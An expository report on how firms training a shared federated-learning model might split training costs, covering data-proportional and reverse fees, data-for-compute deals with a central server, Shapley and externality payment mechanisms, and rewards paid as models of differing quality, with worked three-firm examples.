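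In an example with equal costs and an accuracy gap that shrinks with the square root of the data, agents who would each collect some data alone collect at least one and a half times as much in a group of three or more, and the multiple approaches three as the group grows very large. But each agent is exactly as well off as it would have been alone, because the extra data costs it as much as it gains from the better model. The benefit goes to the people who use the model, which may suit a regulator but gives firms little reason to set up such a scheme. The basic form of the scheme also requires the server to know each agent's costs.

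A coalition could make a cruder version of the threat by giving the model only to firms that contribute all their data. This would work on the linear curve, where all three firms gain from contributing everything. On the squared curve, A would leave, since it could no longer reduce its payment by withholding data. The coalition would also have to know how much data each firm had, and firms might misreport it.

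*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) rewards agents through a scoring function rather than directly through the model's accuracy. Free-riding is then no longer an equilibrium, but nobody takes part if the marginal cost is too high.

### Lower fees for more data

The coalition could also reverse the rule, so that firms with more data pay less. A simple way is to charge each member in proportion to the data that it did not bring:

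pᵢ = T × (n − nᵢ)/((m − 1) × n).

The three firms would then pay 0.80, 2.45 and 2.76 million. On both curves, all of them still gain from joining, including A, which gains 4.90 million on the linear curve and 3.44 million on the squared one.

In the example, this rule also removes the reason to withhold data. On the linear curve, a firm that contributes more lowers its fee, because the average cost falls. On the squared curve, an extra unit raises the contributor's fee by at most 0.056 million, less than the 0.061 million it adds to the value of the firm's model. All three firms therefore contribute all their data. On the squared curve, this is slightly more than the group's best total of 43.7 units, but the excess costs them only about 0.2 million in total.

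The main problem is that the smallest firm pays the most. On the linear curve, C would drop out if the joint model were worth less than 2.76 million to it, compared with 2.0 million under an equal split. The rule is also awkward in federated learning, where A has already spent 3.6 million on its own computing, because B and C would have to cover the server's whole cost and pay A 2.8 million as well. A discount for data also tempts firms to pad their datasets with records of little use.

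Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, analyse a more precise way of paying for data, which reimburses each agent for the cost of its data and then charges the agent a tax. The tax is the marginal value of data to that agent, multiplied by the amount of data in the coalition that is useful to it. The payments add up to zero, and every equilibrium gives the highest possible total welfare. Payments based on the Shapley value, by contrast, lead agents to contribute more than is worthwhile.

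When everyone's data are equally useful to everyone, all agents pay the same tax, so in effect they split the total cost of the data equally. This is why an equal split also led to the best total in the table above. The mechanism is complicated to run, however, because each agent has to propose a contribution for every other agent and a price for its data. It also requires at least three agents to benefit from each agent's data, so a coalition of two firms couldn't use it.

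### Which kind of fairness applies

Whether the largest contributor deserves a discount depends partly on why the others have less data. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, discuss this in terms of each member's error rate rather than money. If a hospital has little data because it has few resources, the coalition may want all members to have similar error rates, which they call egalitarian fairness. If two hospitals have similar resources but one has put more effort into collecting data, rewarding that one with a lower error rate may seem fairer. Under exact proportional fairness, a member with twice as much data as another would have half the error.

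Splitting the training cost in proportion to data lets a poor hospital with few records join cheaply, but it also charges a hospital more for making the effort to collect data. The number of records alone doesn't show whether a hospital has more data because it has more money or because it made more effort.

Donahue and Kleinberg also drop the assumption that the joint model is equally good for everyone. Each member wants to estimate its own average, and the true averages differ. The joint estimate weights members by their data, so it fits the largest member best. In one example, a member with 6 samples trains with a member with 40. The small member's expected error is 1.73, which is 6.9 times the large member's 0.251, while the large member has 6.7 times as much data. The large member would have an error of 0.25 alone, so it should leave. By the same formula, the small member would also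 do better alone, with an error of 1.67.

If the large member has only 20 samples, training together reduces the small member's error from 1.67 to 1.57 and the large member's from 0.5 to 0.491. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that in the standard form of federated learning, whenever every member is at least as accurate as it would be alone, a smaller member's error is no higher than proportionality would suggest. Small members therefore already do relatively well in any coalition that all its members would join for accuracy alone. When both members would be more accurate alone, as with 6 and 40 samples, no split of the bill can keep them together unless joint training also saves them money.

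### What a count of records misses

Data-proportional and reverse rules both need a measure of data, and a count of records is often a poor one. It may not even reflect the cost of computing, because one firm's record may be a line in a table and another's a long document with thousands of tokens.

Duplicates raise a different problem. Suppose all 9 of B's units are copies of records that A holds, as could happen if two hospitals treat the same patients. The coalition has only 40 distinct units, but if it trains on all 49, B's copies add 0.9 million to the bill on the linear curve. It is reasonable to charge B for the copies, because they use computing time, but not to give B a discount for them under the reverse rule. Removing the duplicates before training would save money, but the members would have to decide whose records to count, and finding the copies is harder when the data never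 leave their owners.

Low-quality records cost as much to process as good ones. When members are estimating an average, records with four times the error variance are worth a quarter as much, so 36 noisy units help no more than 9 clean ones. A firm may have no choice about how noisy its data are. Alkarmi and colleagues point out that members with stricter privacy requirements add more noise to their contributions. Such a member would still pay the full data-proportional charge, even though its data help the others less.

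A hospital with a few dozen cases of a rare disease pays little when fees are proportional to data. If members that brought more data paid less instead, the hospital would pay one of the highest fees, even if the others needed its records the most.

Alkarmi and colleagues allow for such differences by giving a separate weight to how useful each agent's data is to each other agent. No single count per firm can replace these weights, because the same records may be valuable to one member and useless to another. Karimireddy and colleagues' results require every data point to have the same value, which they acknowledge is a significant limitation. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest that a future version of proportional fairness could use data quality rather than quantity.

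A coalition that only wants to recover its computing costs can avoid much of this penalty by charging firms for measured computing use. If it wants to reward firms for their data, it has to estimate how much each firm's records improve the model for the others.

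## When will a central server pay for training in return for data?

If charging members according to their data drives out the firm with the most data, the members can look for someone else to pay for training. In a data-for-compute arrangement, the server pays and gets data in return. It might pay for all of the training, as a software company could do for hospitals whose records it wants to learn from. It might instead leave training to the members and take over some of their other computing work. Or it might charge a joining fee and waive it for certain firms.

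Consumers make a similar trade when they use a free app. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) show in *A Model of the Data Economy* that a company can do well by giving away a service that is costly to produce, because each transaction generates data. This works if data fetch a high enough price or if the company is good at collecting them. More often the customer pays a reduced price rather than nothing, which Brookings' *The Partial Data Barter Trades of the Digital Economy* calls partial data barter. A server that pays only part of the training bill offers the same kind of discount.

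### What each side has to gain

A central server will pay for training only if the data or the resulting model is worth at least as much to it as its share of the cost. A neutral server with no use for the data therefore can't pay unless someone else funds it.

For the firms, the stand-alone test needs one more term, Lᵢ, for the loss that member i suffers by giving the server access. This loss could come from leaks of confidential information, or from customers who switch to a product that the server builds with the data. The condition becomes

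v(n) − pᵢ − Lᵢ ≥ v(nᵢ) − T(nᵢ).

If the server pays the full cost of training, a firm can lose up to the value of the improvement in its model plus the money it saves by not training alone, without ending up worse off. The table shows these amounts, in millions of euros, for the three firms on the squared curve, where the server pays 6.0 million.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra value from the joint model | 1.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
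| Cost of training alone, now saved | 3.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Gain before any loss from access | 4.24 | 8.20 | 15.04 |
| Gain per unit of data | 0.12 | 0.91 | 3.76 |

Firm A refuses once the server's access costs it more than 4.24 million, which is 12% of what the joint model is worth to A. Firm C would accept a loss of up to 42% of the joint model's value to it. All three firms sign the same contract, but C gets about 32 times as much per unit of data as A does, because the model C could train alone would be much worse.

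Paying the whole bill is also an expensive way for the server to persuade A to join. A already gains 2.24 million under an equal split, and the server's 6.0 million raises that gain by only 2.0 million. The other 4.0 million goes to B and C, which would have joined anyway.

The server may have little reason to include A. Suppose it has no data of its own and values a model as much as each firm does. With only B and C, it would pay 0.42 million to train on 13 units and get a model worth 30.35 million. Adding A's data would raise the value by 5.65 million and the bill by 5.58 million, so the server would gain only 0.07 million. B and C would each lose 5.65 million if A stayed out, but the server makes the offer.

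Since the server pays for every unit and counts only its own benefit, it would prefer to train on about 28 units. The best amount for the server and the three firms together is 49. By stopping at 28, the server would gain 2.1 million and each firm would lose 1.9 million. The firms should therefore insist that the contract specify how much data the server will use or how good the model must be.

### Computing in exchange for data, without money

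*An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning Based on Multiple Resource Exchange* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exchange of computing power for data, without payment. A model owner has idle computing power but no data, and the data owners around it have plenty of data but little computing power. The data owners in the paper are user devices near a network server, but the same logic could apply to firms.

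Each data owner has work of its own, C_own, measured in processor cycles. Joining adds a training task of C_train = c × I × D cycles, where D is its number of records, I the number of local training iterations and c the cycles needed per record. If its machine can handle at most C_max, the data owner passes the excess to the model owner:

C_off = C_own + C_train − C_max.

For example, a data owner with a capacity of 100, other work that takes 70 and a training task that takes 50 would hand over 20 of its other work to the model owner. It does the training itself, so the training data stay where they are. However, it has to send the model owner the input data for the work it hands over, which would be a problem for a firm whose other work is also confidential.

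The model owner selects every data owner whose C_off is greater than zero. Dong and colleagues assume that a data owner wants to take part only if training needs more computing power than it has. If the data owner in the example had only 40 units of its own work, it could handle the training task without help, so the model owner would not select it.

The model owner then tries to make the slowest participant finish each round as early as possible:

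minimise the largest Tₙ, where Tₙ = (c × I × D)/f + H/r.

The first term is the time participant n spends on training, where f is the processor speed it devotes to the task. The second is the time it needs to send its results, where H is the size of the model update plus the inputs for the work it hands over, and r is the transmission rate. The model owner's computing power and the total bandwidth are limited, and each round has a time limit. At the optimum all participants finish together, because otherwise the model owner could speed up the slowest one by giving it resources from the others. The algorithm finds the best processor speeds for a given allocation of bandwidth and transmission power, then updates that allocation, repeating both steps until the time stops falling.

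Dong and colleagues simulated 50 data owners training a model to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They report accuracy above 95%, rising to over 99% after 50 rounds. Their method was faster than dividing the bandwidth equally, but only marginally faster than giving every participant the same processor speed, because computing took little of the total time.

This is good evidence that the training works, but not much evidence about whether firms would accept the exchange. Digit recognition is an easy task, and each data owner received a fresh random sample of the same images before every round, so leaving out some owners barely reduced accuracy. If A had spare capacity in its own data centre, the selection rule would exclude A, and with it 36 of the coalition's 49 units of data.

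The method also minimises time and has no term for fairness. Suppose three data owners each have a capacity of 100 units and take on the same training task of 50 units. An owner already using all its capacity would hand over 50 units of work, one using 70 units would hand over 20, and one using 40 would not be selected. Their reward depends on how busy their machines are, even if their data are equally useful.

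### Waiving fees until others join

A server may have to pay only the first few clients to join. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (Hu, Ngo et al., 2023) assumes that a client joins if the improvement in its model is worth at least its cost of joining, which includes the server's enrolment fee, communication and the loss of privacy. Since the improvement depends on how many others take part, a coalition can stay empty even though a large one would benefit its members.

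One proposed solution is for the server to waive the fee for the clients with the lowest costs and compensate them for their loss of privacy until the coalition is large enough that others join without being paid.

Suppose six firms have equal amounts of data, and a model trained by k of them is worth 10 × (1 − 1/k) million euros more to each than its own model. Joining costs them 5.5, 6.0, 6.5, 7.0, 7.5 and 9.0 million. The first firm to join would gain nothing and the second 5.0 million, so neither joins. If the server covers the costs of the two firms with the lowest costs, it spends 11.5 million. The third firm then gains 6.67 million at a cost of 6.5 million, so it joins, and the fourth and fifth follow. The sixth would gain only 8.33 million and stays out. With five members, each gains 8.0 million, so the first two would stay even if they paid their own costs.

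Hu and colleagues note that the server could pay each client only the difference between the client's cost and its expected gain. In this example, it would pay the first firm 5.5 million and the second 1.0 million, or 6.5 million in total.

The scheme saves money only if enough firms join unpaid. In one case, each new client's cost exactly equals its gain, and the server ends up paying everyone. The clients also respond only to the coalition's expected or current size, whereas a real firm that had heard about the waivers might hold out for one. The firms that did pay might object too, because in the example all five members bring the same amount of data but two join for free.

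When firms have different amounts of data, the server looks for the cheapest group of firms whose combined data would reach the tipping point. That group could be a single large firm. For example, under the data-proportional split on the squared curve, waiving 0.17 million of A's fee would be enough to keep A if access costs A nothing. This is far less than the whole bill.

### When the server competes with the firms

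If the server's operator has its own business, it may use the data to take a firm's customers. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content firm, such as a publisher, that competes with a generative AI company for users. The firm first chooses the share α of its data to hand over, at a fixed price m per unit. The AI company then decides how much data, x, to buy from outside experts at c per unit. The firm keeps a fraction (1 − α)(1 − x) of the users, and the AI company gets the rest.

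If the firm shares a fraction α of its data, an extra unit of expert data wins the AI company a fraction 1 − α of the users. If all the users together are worth r to the AI company and a unit of expert data costs c, buying it is profitable only while (1 − α) × r > c. The firm can therefore stop the AI company from buying expert data by sharing a fraction α = 1 − c/r of its own data.

In their example, the users are worth 1 to either side, expert data costs 0.32 per unit, and the price m is −0.1, so the firm pays the AI company 0.1 for each unit of data it shares. If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys all its data from experts, takes all the users and earns 0.68, while the firm earns nothing. If the firm shares 68% of its data, the AI company no longer gains by buying from experts. The firm then keeps 32% of the users, pays 0.068 and earns 0.252 after the payment. The AI company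 earns 0.748, so both are better off than without sharing.

In this basic model, any positive price leaves the AI company worse off than if the firm had shared nothing, because experts can replace all of the firm's data. In a more general version, where the two sources can overlap less, some positive prices benefit both sides. If expert data costs at least as much as the users are worth, the AI company has no threat to make, and no price makes sharing worthwhile for both. In the model, the AI company must also accept whatever the firm offers at the set price, though a real company could refuse.

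Taitler and colleagues leave out any benefit the firm might get from a better model, so their result doesn't carry over directly to joint training. But it affects how A should calculate its loss from access. The server's model would be worth 30.35 million with only B and C's data, and 36 million with A's data as well. If the server is going to launch a competing product either way, A should count only the extra customers it would lose because its data improves the product.

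### Who controls the model and the data afterwards

Ownership of the finished model affects what both sides get. Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, drew on a workshop and discussions with 15 experts from health, finance and energy. The parties can share the rights to the model equally, divide them differently or give them all to one party. In the European Union, they can settle this beforehand in a research and development agreement, which covers ownership and access, registration of rights, licensing, and what happens to the rights if the agreement ends. Shared ownership may limit commercial use. This would protect the firms but reduce what the server can earn, and so how much of the training cost it will pay.

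The party that runs the server also decides how to combine the updates and when to update the model, which gives it considerable influence over the model's accuracy and bias. Barbereau and colleagues add that whoever initiates a project usually controls it and might use that position to lock in the participants. They suggest regulators or public computing centres as neutral operators. A public centre might be easier to trust because it doesn't compete with the firms, but it would need public money or members' fees to cover its costs.

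A free service can become expensive once firms depend on it. If the server paid for the first round of training and charged for the next, C would be willing to pay up to 15.04 million, even though training alone would cost it only 0.04 million. If C had let its own engineers go in the meantime, the server could raise the price further, by up to the cost of hiring a new team. A firm that receives a permanent copy of the model is better off because it can keep using the old version while it looks for another partner.

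Firms also depend on the server to keep paying until training is finished. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) shows that members can have a worse model than they would have trained alone for hundreds of rounds before joint training benefits them. If the server stopped paying partway through, they could end up worse off than if they had trained alone. Capping each member's contribution in every round to limit this shortfall can drive all contributions to zero if the cap is too strict. The paper instead proposes a guarantee that takes effect after an announced grace period. In its experiments, members then did at least as well as alone in nearly all rounds, provided that their data weren't too different.

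The server might also use the data for other purposes. If the firms pool their data, the server has a copy and can train more models without paying again, unless the contract forbids it. With federated learning, the server may still be able to reuse the first model, but it has to ask the firms to train again if it wants another, which gives them a chance to renegotiate.

The firms can reuse their data too. Center for Data Innovation's *No, the Data Economy Is Not a Barter Economy* (2021) objects to the comparison with barter because people who trade apples for bananas no longer have the apples, while people who share data still have the data. A firm that shares its records does keep them, but it may value being the only one to have them. Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that a seller loses a fraction of its data with each sale, to represent lost market power, privacy rules or the cost of the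 transaction. They note that without such a loss, every firm in their model would sell all its data to all the others.

Data also lose value with age. Under accounting rules, firms write data off over three years, as they do software, but Farboodi and Veldkamp find that the right rate depends on how quickly the thing being predicted changes. Data on consumers' tastes should stay useful longer than data on stock-market orders. When data age quickly, the server will need more from the firms, so they can bargain again and are less likely to regret having accepted too little the first time.

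### Putting a price on the exchange

The contract may not state a price for the data, which makes it hard to tell whether the exchange is fair. Brookings defines the payment for data as the difference between the actual price and what the price would have been without the data. To apply this to the three firms, we have to decide what they would otherwise have paid. Compared with an equal split, each firm saves 2.0 million, so A gets 0.06 million per unit of data, B 0.22 million and C 0.50 million. Compared with a data-proportional split, all three get 0.12 million per unit. Neither calculation includes the value of the better model.

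Tax authorities have run into the same difficulty with social media. Italy has brought proceedings against Meta, LinkedIn and X on the theory that users give data in exchange for their accounts, which would make the exchange subject to value-added tax (VAT). The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2025) reports that Italy bases the tax on the cost of providing the service, but *Italy*, on the Czech tax site Danovky.cz, reports that the basis is the value of the data. For the three firms' exchange with the server, the first basis would be 6.0 million, and the second could be several times that.

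The EU's VAT Committee, an advisory body, agreed in 2018 that digital services provided free in return for personal data are not taxable, partly because the parties usually haven't agreed on a measurable value. Another reason was that the user is not a taxable person, which presumably wouldn't apply to most firms in a coalition. More recently, the European Commission has distinguished services that are the same for everyone from those that get worse when a user restricts data. It thinks the second kind may be taxable but is hard to value, according to VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee WP 1118* (2025). A server that gives more computing to firms that share more data would be closer to the second kind.

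Firms are more likely to get a low price for their data when the server's operator has little competition. Brookings points out that a company can exercise market power even when its product is free, if the data it collects are worth much more than the product. The three firms could check whether the price is low by getting offers from several operators, or by asking one what it would charge to train the model without any right to use the data.

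### Firms that cannot train alone

The main reply to these objections is that some firms have no other way to get a model. In *Data Assetization via Resources-decoupled Federated Learning*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated training times for language models on 140 billion tokens. With a single Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 133 days and one with 30 billion would take 571 days. With a single V100S, an older chip, the smaller model would take more than four years. They conclude that most data owners lack the computing power to train such models in an acceptable time.

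The server can most easily exploit the firms that need it most, because even a poor offer may be better for them than nothing. If A couldn't train a model on its own, its stand-alone option would be worth zero, and it would accept a loss from access of up to 36 million instead of 4.24 million.

A lack of chips alone doesn't force a firm to trade its data for compute, because it can rent chips. Renting is cheap for small models, as it would be for C on the squared curve. Trading data for compute makes more sense when the model is large, or when the server also provides engineers the firm couldn't hire.

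Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative that uses money. A model owner pays the data owners a total of η, which they divide according to the amount and quality of their data, and they rent computing from separate data centres. Data owner n receives

η × qₙ/q − ρ × xₙ,

where xₙ is the amount of data it provides, qₙ is that amount multiplied by a measure of quality, q is the total for all data owners, and ρ is the cost of computing per unit of data. The model owner keeps the value of the model minus η.

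If η equals the training bill and all the data are equally good, the payment each firm receives for its data exactly covers its computing, just as if the server had paid the bill. But with a separate payment, the firms can see how much they are paid for their data. If another model owner offers more, they can switch to it and keep renting from the same data centre.

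## What would theories of fair cost sharing charge each firm?

Firms that train a model only for their own use have no outside buyer whose price would help indicate what their data are worth. Cost-sharing theory suggests two ways to divide the cost without such a price. The firms can charge each member according to how much it benefits, or according to its marginal contribution, which is how much its joining changes the group's total value after costs. Either method may require side payments, because a member's share of the cost can be negative.

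### Charging for benefit

The simplest method charges each firm in proportion to its gross gain, which is how much more the joint model is worth to it than the model it could train alone. In the three-firm example, A gains 1 million euros, B 8 million and C 15 million, so they pay 0.25, 2.0 and 3.75 million of the 6.0 million bill.

Gross gain leaves out what each firm saves by not training alone. On the squared curve, A saves 3.24 million and C only 0.04 million. To include these savings, the firms can compare what they net together with what they would net separately. Separately they would net 80.5 million in total. Together they net 102 million, which is the value of three copies of the model, at 36 million each, minus the bill. If they divide the extra 21.5 million equally, each ends up 7.16 million better off than alone.

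A nets 31.76 million alone, so under equal net gains it should end up with 38.92 million. Its copy of the model is worth only 36 million, so it pays nothing and receives 2.92 million from the others. B pays 1.04 million and C pays 7.88 million. Equally strong bargainers might well agree on this division.

### The Shapley value step by step

The Shapley value, used earlier to average what each member adds to the bill, can also average what each member adds to the group's value. That value is what the model is worth to all members, minus the bill. For example, B and C would each have a copy of the model worth 30.35 million euros, and their bill would be 0.42 million, for a group value of 60.28 million. The table shows what each firm adds when it joins, in millions of euros on the squared curve.

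| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31.76 | 34.66 | 35.58 |
| A, C, B | 31.76 | 35.28 | 34.96 |
| B, A, C | 38.62 | 27.80 | 35.58 |
| B, C, A | 41.72 | 27.80 | 32.48 |
| C, A, B | 45.76 | 35.28 | 20.96 |
| C, B, A | 41.72 | 39.32 | 20.96 |
| Average | 38.56 | 33.36 | 30.09 |

In the order B, C, A, for example, B starts alone with 27.80 million. C raises the total to 60.28 million, adding 32.48 million, and A raises it to 102 million, adding 41.72 million. On average, A adds 2.56 million more than its copy of the model is worth, so it receives that amount. B and C add less than their copies are worth, so each pays the difference.

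| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | A gains | B gains | C gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gross gain | 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.75 | 3.99 | 6.20 | 11.29 |
| Equal net gains | −2.92 | 1.04 | 7.88 | 7.16 | 7.16 | 7.16 |
| Shapley value | −2.56 | 2.64 | 5.91 | 6.80 | 5.56 | 9.13 |

All three divisions are in the core, because no firm or pair of firms would do better by leaving. A and C could net 66.72 million without B, so they will stay only if B pays at least 0.72 million. C has to pay at least 0.42 million to keep A and B. B and C will leave if they have to give A more than 5.72 million. The division with equal net gains comes closest to failing this test, because it gives A and C together only 0.32 million more than they would net as a pair.

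The firms therefore can't use the core alone to choose a rule, because the coalition could hold together with A receiving as much as 5.72 million or paying as much as 4.24 million.

### Why the firm with the most data gets paid

A receives money under equal net gains because it gains little from a better model. Even if A paid nothing, joining would make it only 4.24 million better off, less than the 7.16 million each firm should gain under this rule.

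Under the Shapley value, A receives money because its data help the others. If A joins last, its data make the model worth 5.65 million more to each of B and C, or 11.3 million in total, and add 5.58 million to the bill. Charging by gross gain ignores this benefit to the others and only divides the bill, so no firm can receive money, however useful its data are.

The shape of the cost curve makes little difference here. On the linear curve, A would receive 3.03 million under equal net gains and 3.00 million under the Shapley value.

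It makes a great deal of difference whether the firms apply the Shapley value to the bill alone or also to what the model is worth. On the squared curve, T(n) = kn², two firms with nᵢ and nⱼ units of data cost 2knᵢnⱼ more together than separately. Whichever joins later adds this amount, so on average each of them bears half. Adding up these halves and firm i's own cost gives

knᵢ² + knᵢ(n − nᵢ) = knᵢn = T × nᵢ/n.

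This is the data-proportional split, which charges A 4.41 million and causes it to leave. Firms that agree to "use the Shapley value" therefore still have to decide whether to count the benefits, which determines whether A pays 4.41 million or receives 2.56 million.

### Payments that change how much firms contribute

The calculation so far treats the amount of data each firm contributes as fixed. When firms can choose how much data to contribute, the payments also have to give them a reason to contribute the right amount.

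In 2023, Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, adapted a method that economists had proposed for financing public goods. A member whose costs are above the average of the other members' costs receives a subsidy, and one whose costs are below that average pays a tax:

tᵢ = b × (cᵢ − average cost of the other members).

Here tᵢ is the money member i receives, cᵢ is its cost and b is the rate of the subsidy. The payments always sum to zero. If costs rise in proportion to data and every member contributes something, the right rate leads the members to maximize welfare. The coalition can define welfare as the average net benefit, the net benefit of the worst-off member, or something in between. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method produced higher welfare than standard federated learning.

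Suppose firms A, B and C pay for their own computing on the linear curve, at 3.6, 0.9 and 0.4 million. With a subsidy rate of two thirds, A receives 1.97 million, B pays 0.73 million and C pays 1.23 million, so each bears 1.63 million. This equal split is also the rule that gave the best total when all three valued the model equally.

This method compensates members for what they spend, even if their data are of little use to the others. In *You Get What You Give*, Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025) instead proposed payments that match each member's benefit to its Shapley contribution, a condition they call reciprocal fairness. Alkarmi and colleagues compared these Shapley payments with the externality mechanism, the refund and tax on data described earlier.

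In their model, agent i gets a benefit of aᵢ = 1 − ξᵢ^(−β). The quantity ξᵢ is 1 plus all the data in the coalition, with each unit weighted by how useful it is to agent i. A larger β means that the benefit grows faster with data. The money agent i receives is then:

- **Shapley mechanism:** tᵢ = φᵢ − aᵢ
- **Externality mechanism:** tᵢ = γᵢsᵢ − βξᵢ^(−β−1) × (ξᵢ − 1)

Here φᵢ is the agent's Shapley share of the total benefit, sᵢ is the amount of data it contributes and γᵢ is its cost per unit. Under the Shapley mechanism, an agent ends up with φᵢ minus its own costs. Under the externality mechanism, γᵢsᵢ is the refund and the rest is the tax, where βξᵢ^(−β−1) is the benefit of one more useful unit of data.

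#### Too much data

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the Shapley mechanism never maximizes total welfare when all agents contribute some but not all of their data. At least one agent contributes too much. The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over small groups as well as large ones, and an extra record is worth more to a group with little data. It therefore rewards agents partly for improvements they would have made to groups that never formed.

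If three firms contribute equal amounts of data and value the model by the formula in the three-firm example, the reward for one more unit of data under this mechanism is about 2.7 times what that unit is worth to the coalition.

That figure depends on how the mechanism values small groups. It counts the value of a group's data to all the agents, including those outside the group. If it counted only the value to the group's own members, as in the Shapley table above, the reward would be about 1.3 times the unit's worth.

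The choice also affects which firms stay. For the three firms, the version that counts everyone would credit B and C with a combined 56.3 million before they paid any of the bill. They could net 60.3 million by leaving together, so this division is outside the core.

#### Members that would do better alone

Agents whose data are equally useful to everyone and cost the same never do worse under the Shapley mechanism than alone, but agents whose data differ can. For example, a hospital's records might help hardly any other member, while the others' records help it a great deal. Its Shapley share then consists almost entirely of what its records add to its own model. Its records add less to a model that already uses other hospitals' data than to one trained from scratch, so its share is smaller than the value of the model it could train alone.

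The coalition could cover the shortfall with an advance payment, but someone would have to fund it. The externality mechanism doesn't have this problem as long as no agent's data harm another's model. Each agent's result depends on how much useful data it receives, and at the best total it always receives at least as much as it would have collected alone.

#### What the externality mechanism gives up

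Under the externality mechanism, agents' benefits no longer match their contributions. Alkarmi and colleagues measure this match by dividing each agent's benefit, including payments, by its Shapley share and taking the lowest ratio in the coalition. The Shapley mechanism scores 1.000 by design.

With three agents whose data are equally useful to everyone, the externality mechanism also scores 1.000. In a mixed case, where the usefulness weights range from 0.4 to 3, it scores 0.801. One agent receives 1.39 times its Shapley share, and a second receives 0.801 times its share. One of the other agents finds the second agent's data three times as useful as its own.

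If every agent contributes the same amount of equally useful data at the same cost, neither mechanism results in payments between them. The choice between the mechanisms therefore probably matters little for the existing networks of similar-sized members.

The researchers also trained real models on MNIST, with three agents holding 400 images each. At a cost of 0.001 per image, all agents took part under both mechanisms, and accuracy and welfare were similar. At 0.01 per image, some agents would have done better alone than under the Shapley mechanism. The Shapley mechanism still produced slightly higher accuracy because it drew in more data, but the externality mechanism produced higher welfare.

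Agents wanted to leave in this test even though their images were all of the same kind, and in theory the Shapley mechanism keeps such agents in. Their contributions kept fluctuating under that mechanism, so they had probably not settled at the equilibrium that the theory assumes. The test supports the finding that the Shapley mechanism draws in too much data. It provides less evidence about agents with different data, some of whom the mechanism can, in theory, drive out.

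Some data make other members' models worse, for example when two hospitals label the same disease differently. Under the externality mechanism, a member whose data do more harm than good has to pay for the harm and would do better alone. The Shapley mechanism is less strict with a member that is harmed by the others' data. In one simulation, it compensated such a member, which stayed in the group even though its own data did mild harm.

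### Paying members with a better or worse model

All of these payments require members to have money to spare. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a hospital may have valuable records but no budget to buy into a project, and that members may not agree on how much each should pay. They propose rewarding members with models of different quality instead.

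A trusted central party estimates how much each member's data are worth and works out the Shapley values. It then gives member i a model worth

rᵢ = (φᵢ/φ*)^ρ × v(N),

where φ* is the largest Shapley value, v(N) is the value of the full model and ρ is a number from 0 to 1. The member with the largest Shapley value always gets the full model. If ρ = 1, the other models are worth less in proportion to their owners' Shapley values. If ρ = 0, everyone gets the full model.

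In one of their examples, two parties have data worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3. With ρ = 1, the first party gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 3/5 of that, or 4.8. The second party could have built a model worth 5 alone, so it should refuse to join. Lowering ρ to 0.92 is enough to keep it in the collaboration.

The central party produces a weaker model for one member by adding random noise to the outcomes in the other members' records before training. The member's own records stay clean, so it can't improve the model by training on them again. The result ranges from the full model, with no noise, to the model the member's own data would produce, with unlimited noise.

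They measure a model's value by how much the data reduce uncertainty about its parameters, because members may not agree on a set of test cases. One hospital might care most about predictions for women and another about predictions for young patients. The measure is only a rough guide to accuracy. In two of their experiments, members' predictions got worse about 15% of the time even though the measure had improved.

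#### More than one fair rule

Sim and colleagues require a fair scheme to meet four conditions. Members with useless data get nothing, and members with equally useful data get equal rewards. A member whose data are more useful than another's gets a larger reward, and a member that improves its own data gets more than before.

These conditions allow more than one rule. The usual Shapley value averages the amount by which a member improves each group's model. In *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) average the percentage improvement instead, and prove that their version meets slightly weaker forms of the same conditions.

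For the three firms, their formula gives small contributors a smaller share of the credit, although they argue that percentages are fairer to such contributors. B's credit falls from 65% of A's to 38%, and C's from 44% to 8%. The formula gives a firm no credit for being the first to join, because a percentage improvement on nothing is undefined. Small firms lose the most from this, since the models they could train alone account for most of their ordinary Shapley value.

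#### The waste in a weaker model

The main objection to such schemes is that they waste value, since a full copy of the model costs the coalition no more than a weakened one. If the three firms used the scheme of Sim and colleagues and measured value in euros, ρ = 1 would give B a model worth 23.5 million and C one worth 15.7 million, and both could do better alone. To stop B and C from training as a pair, ρ would have to fall to about 0.40, even before counting the cost of training. B would then get a model worth 30.4 million and C one worth 25.9 million. Compared with giving every firm the full model, this wastes 15.8 million, more than twice the cost of training it. The firms would still have to decide who pays for training.

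A rule of even exchange would waste slightly more. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (Filter, Möller and Özçep, 2025) requires that any two members gain equally from each other's participation. If A and B trained as a pair, A's model would improve by only 0.74 million, so B's could improve by only 0.74 million too, although a free copy would make B 7.74 million better off. With all three firms, the rule would give B a model worth 31.0 million and C one worth 23.6 million, and would waste 17.4 million.

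Giving a member a weaker model is easier to defend when the server only threatens to do it and never has to, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' scheme. If members can pay, payments are better still, because they move value between members without destroying any.

*Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward. Each member shares its own model's predictions on a public dataset, not its data or model updates, and a host combines these into better predictions that members can train on. A member's contribution φᵢ is the average weight of its predictions in the combination, and the weights add up to 1.

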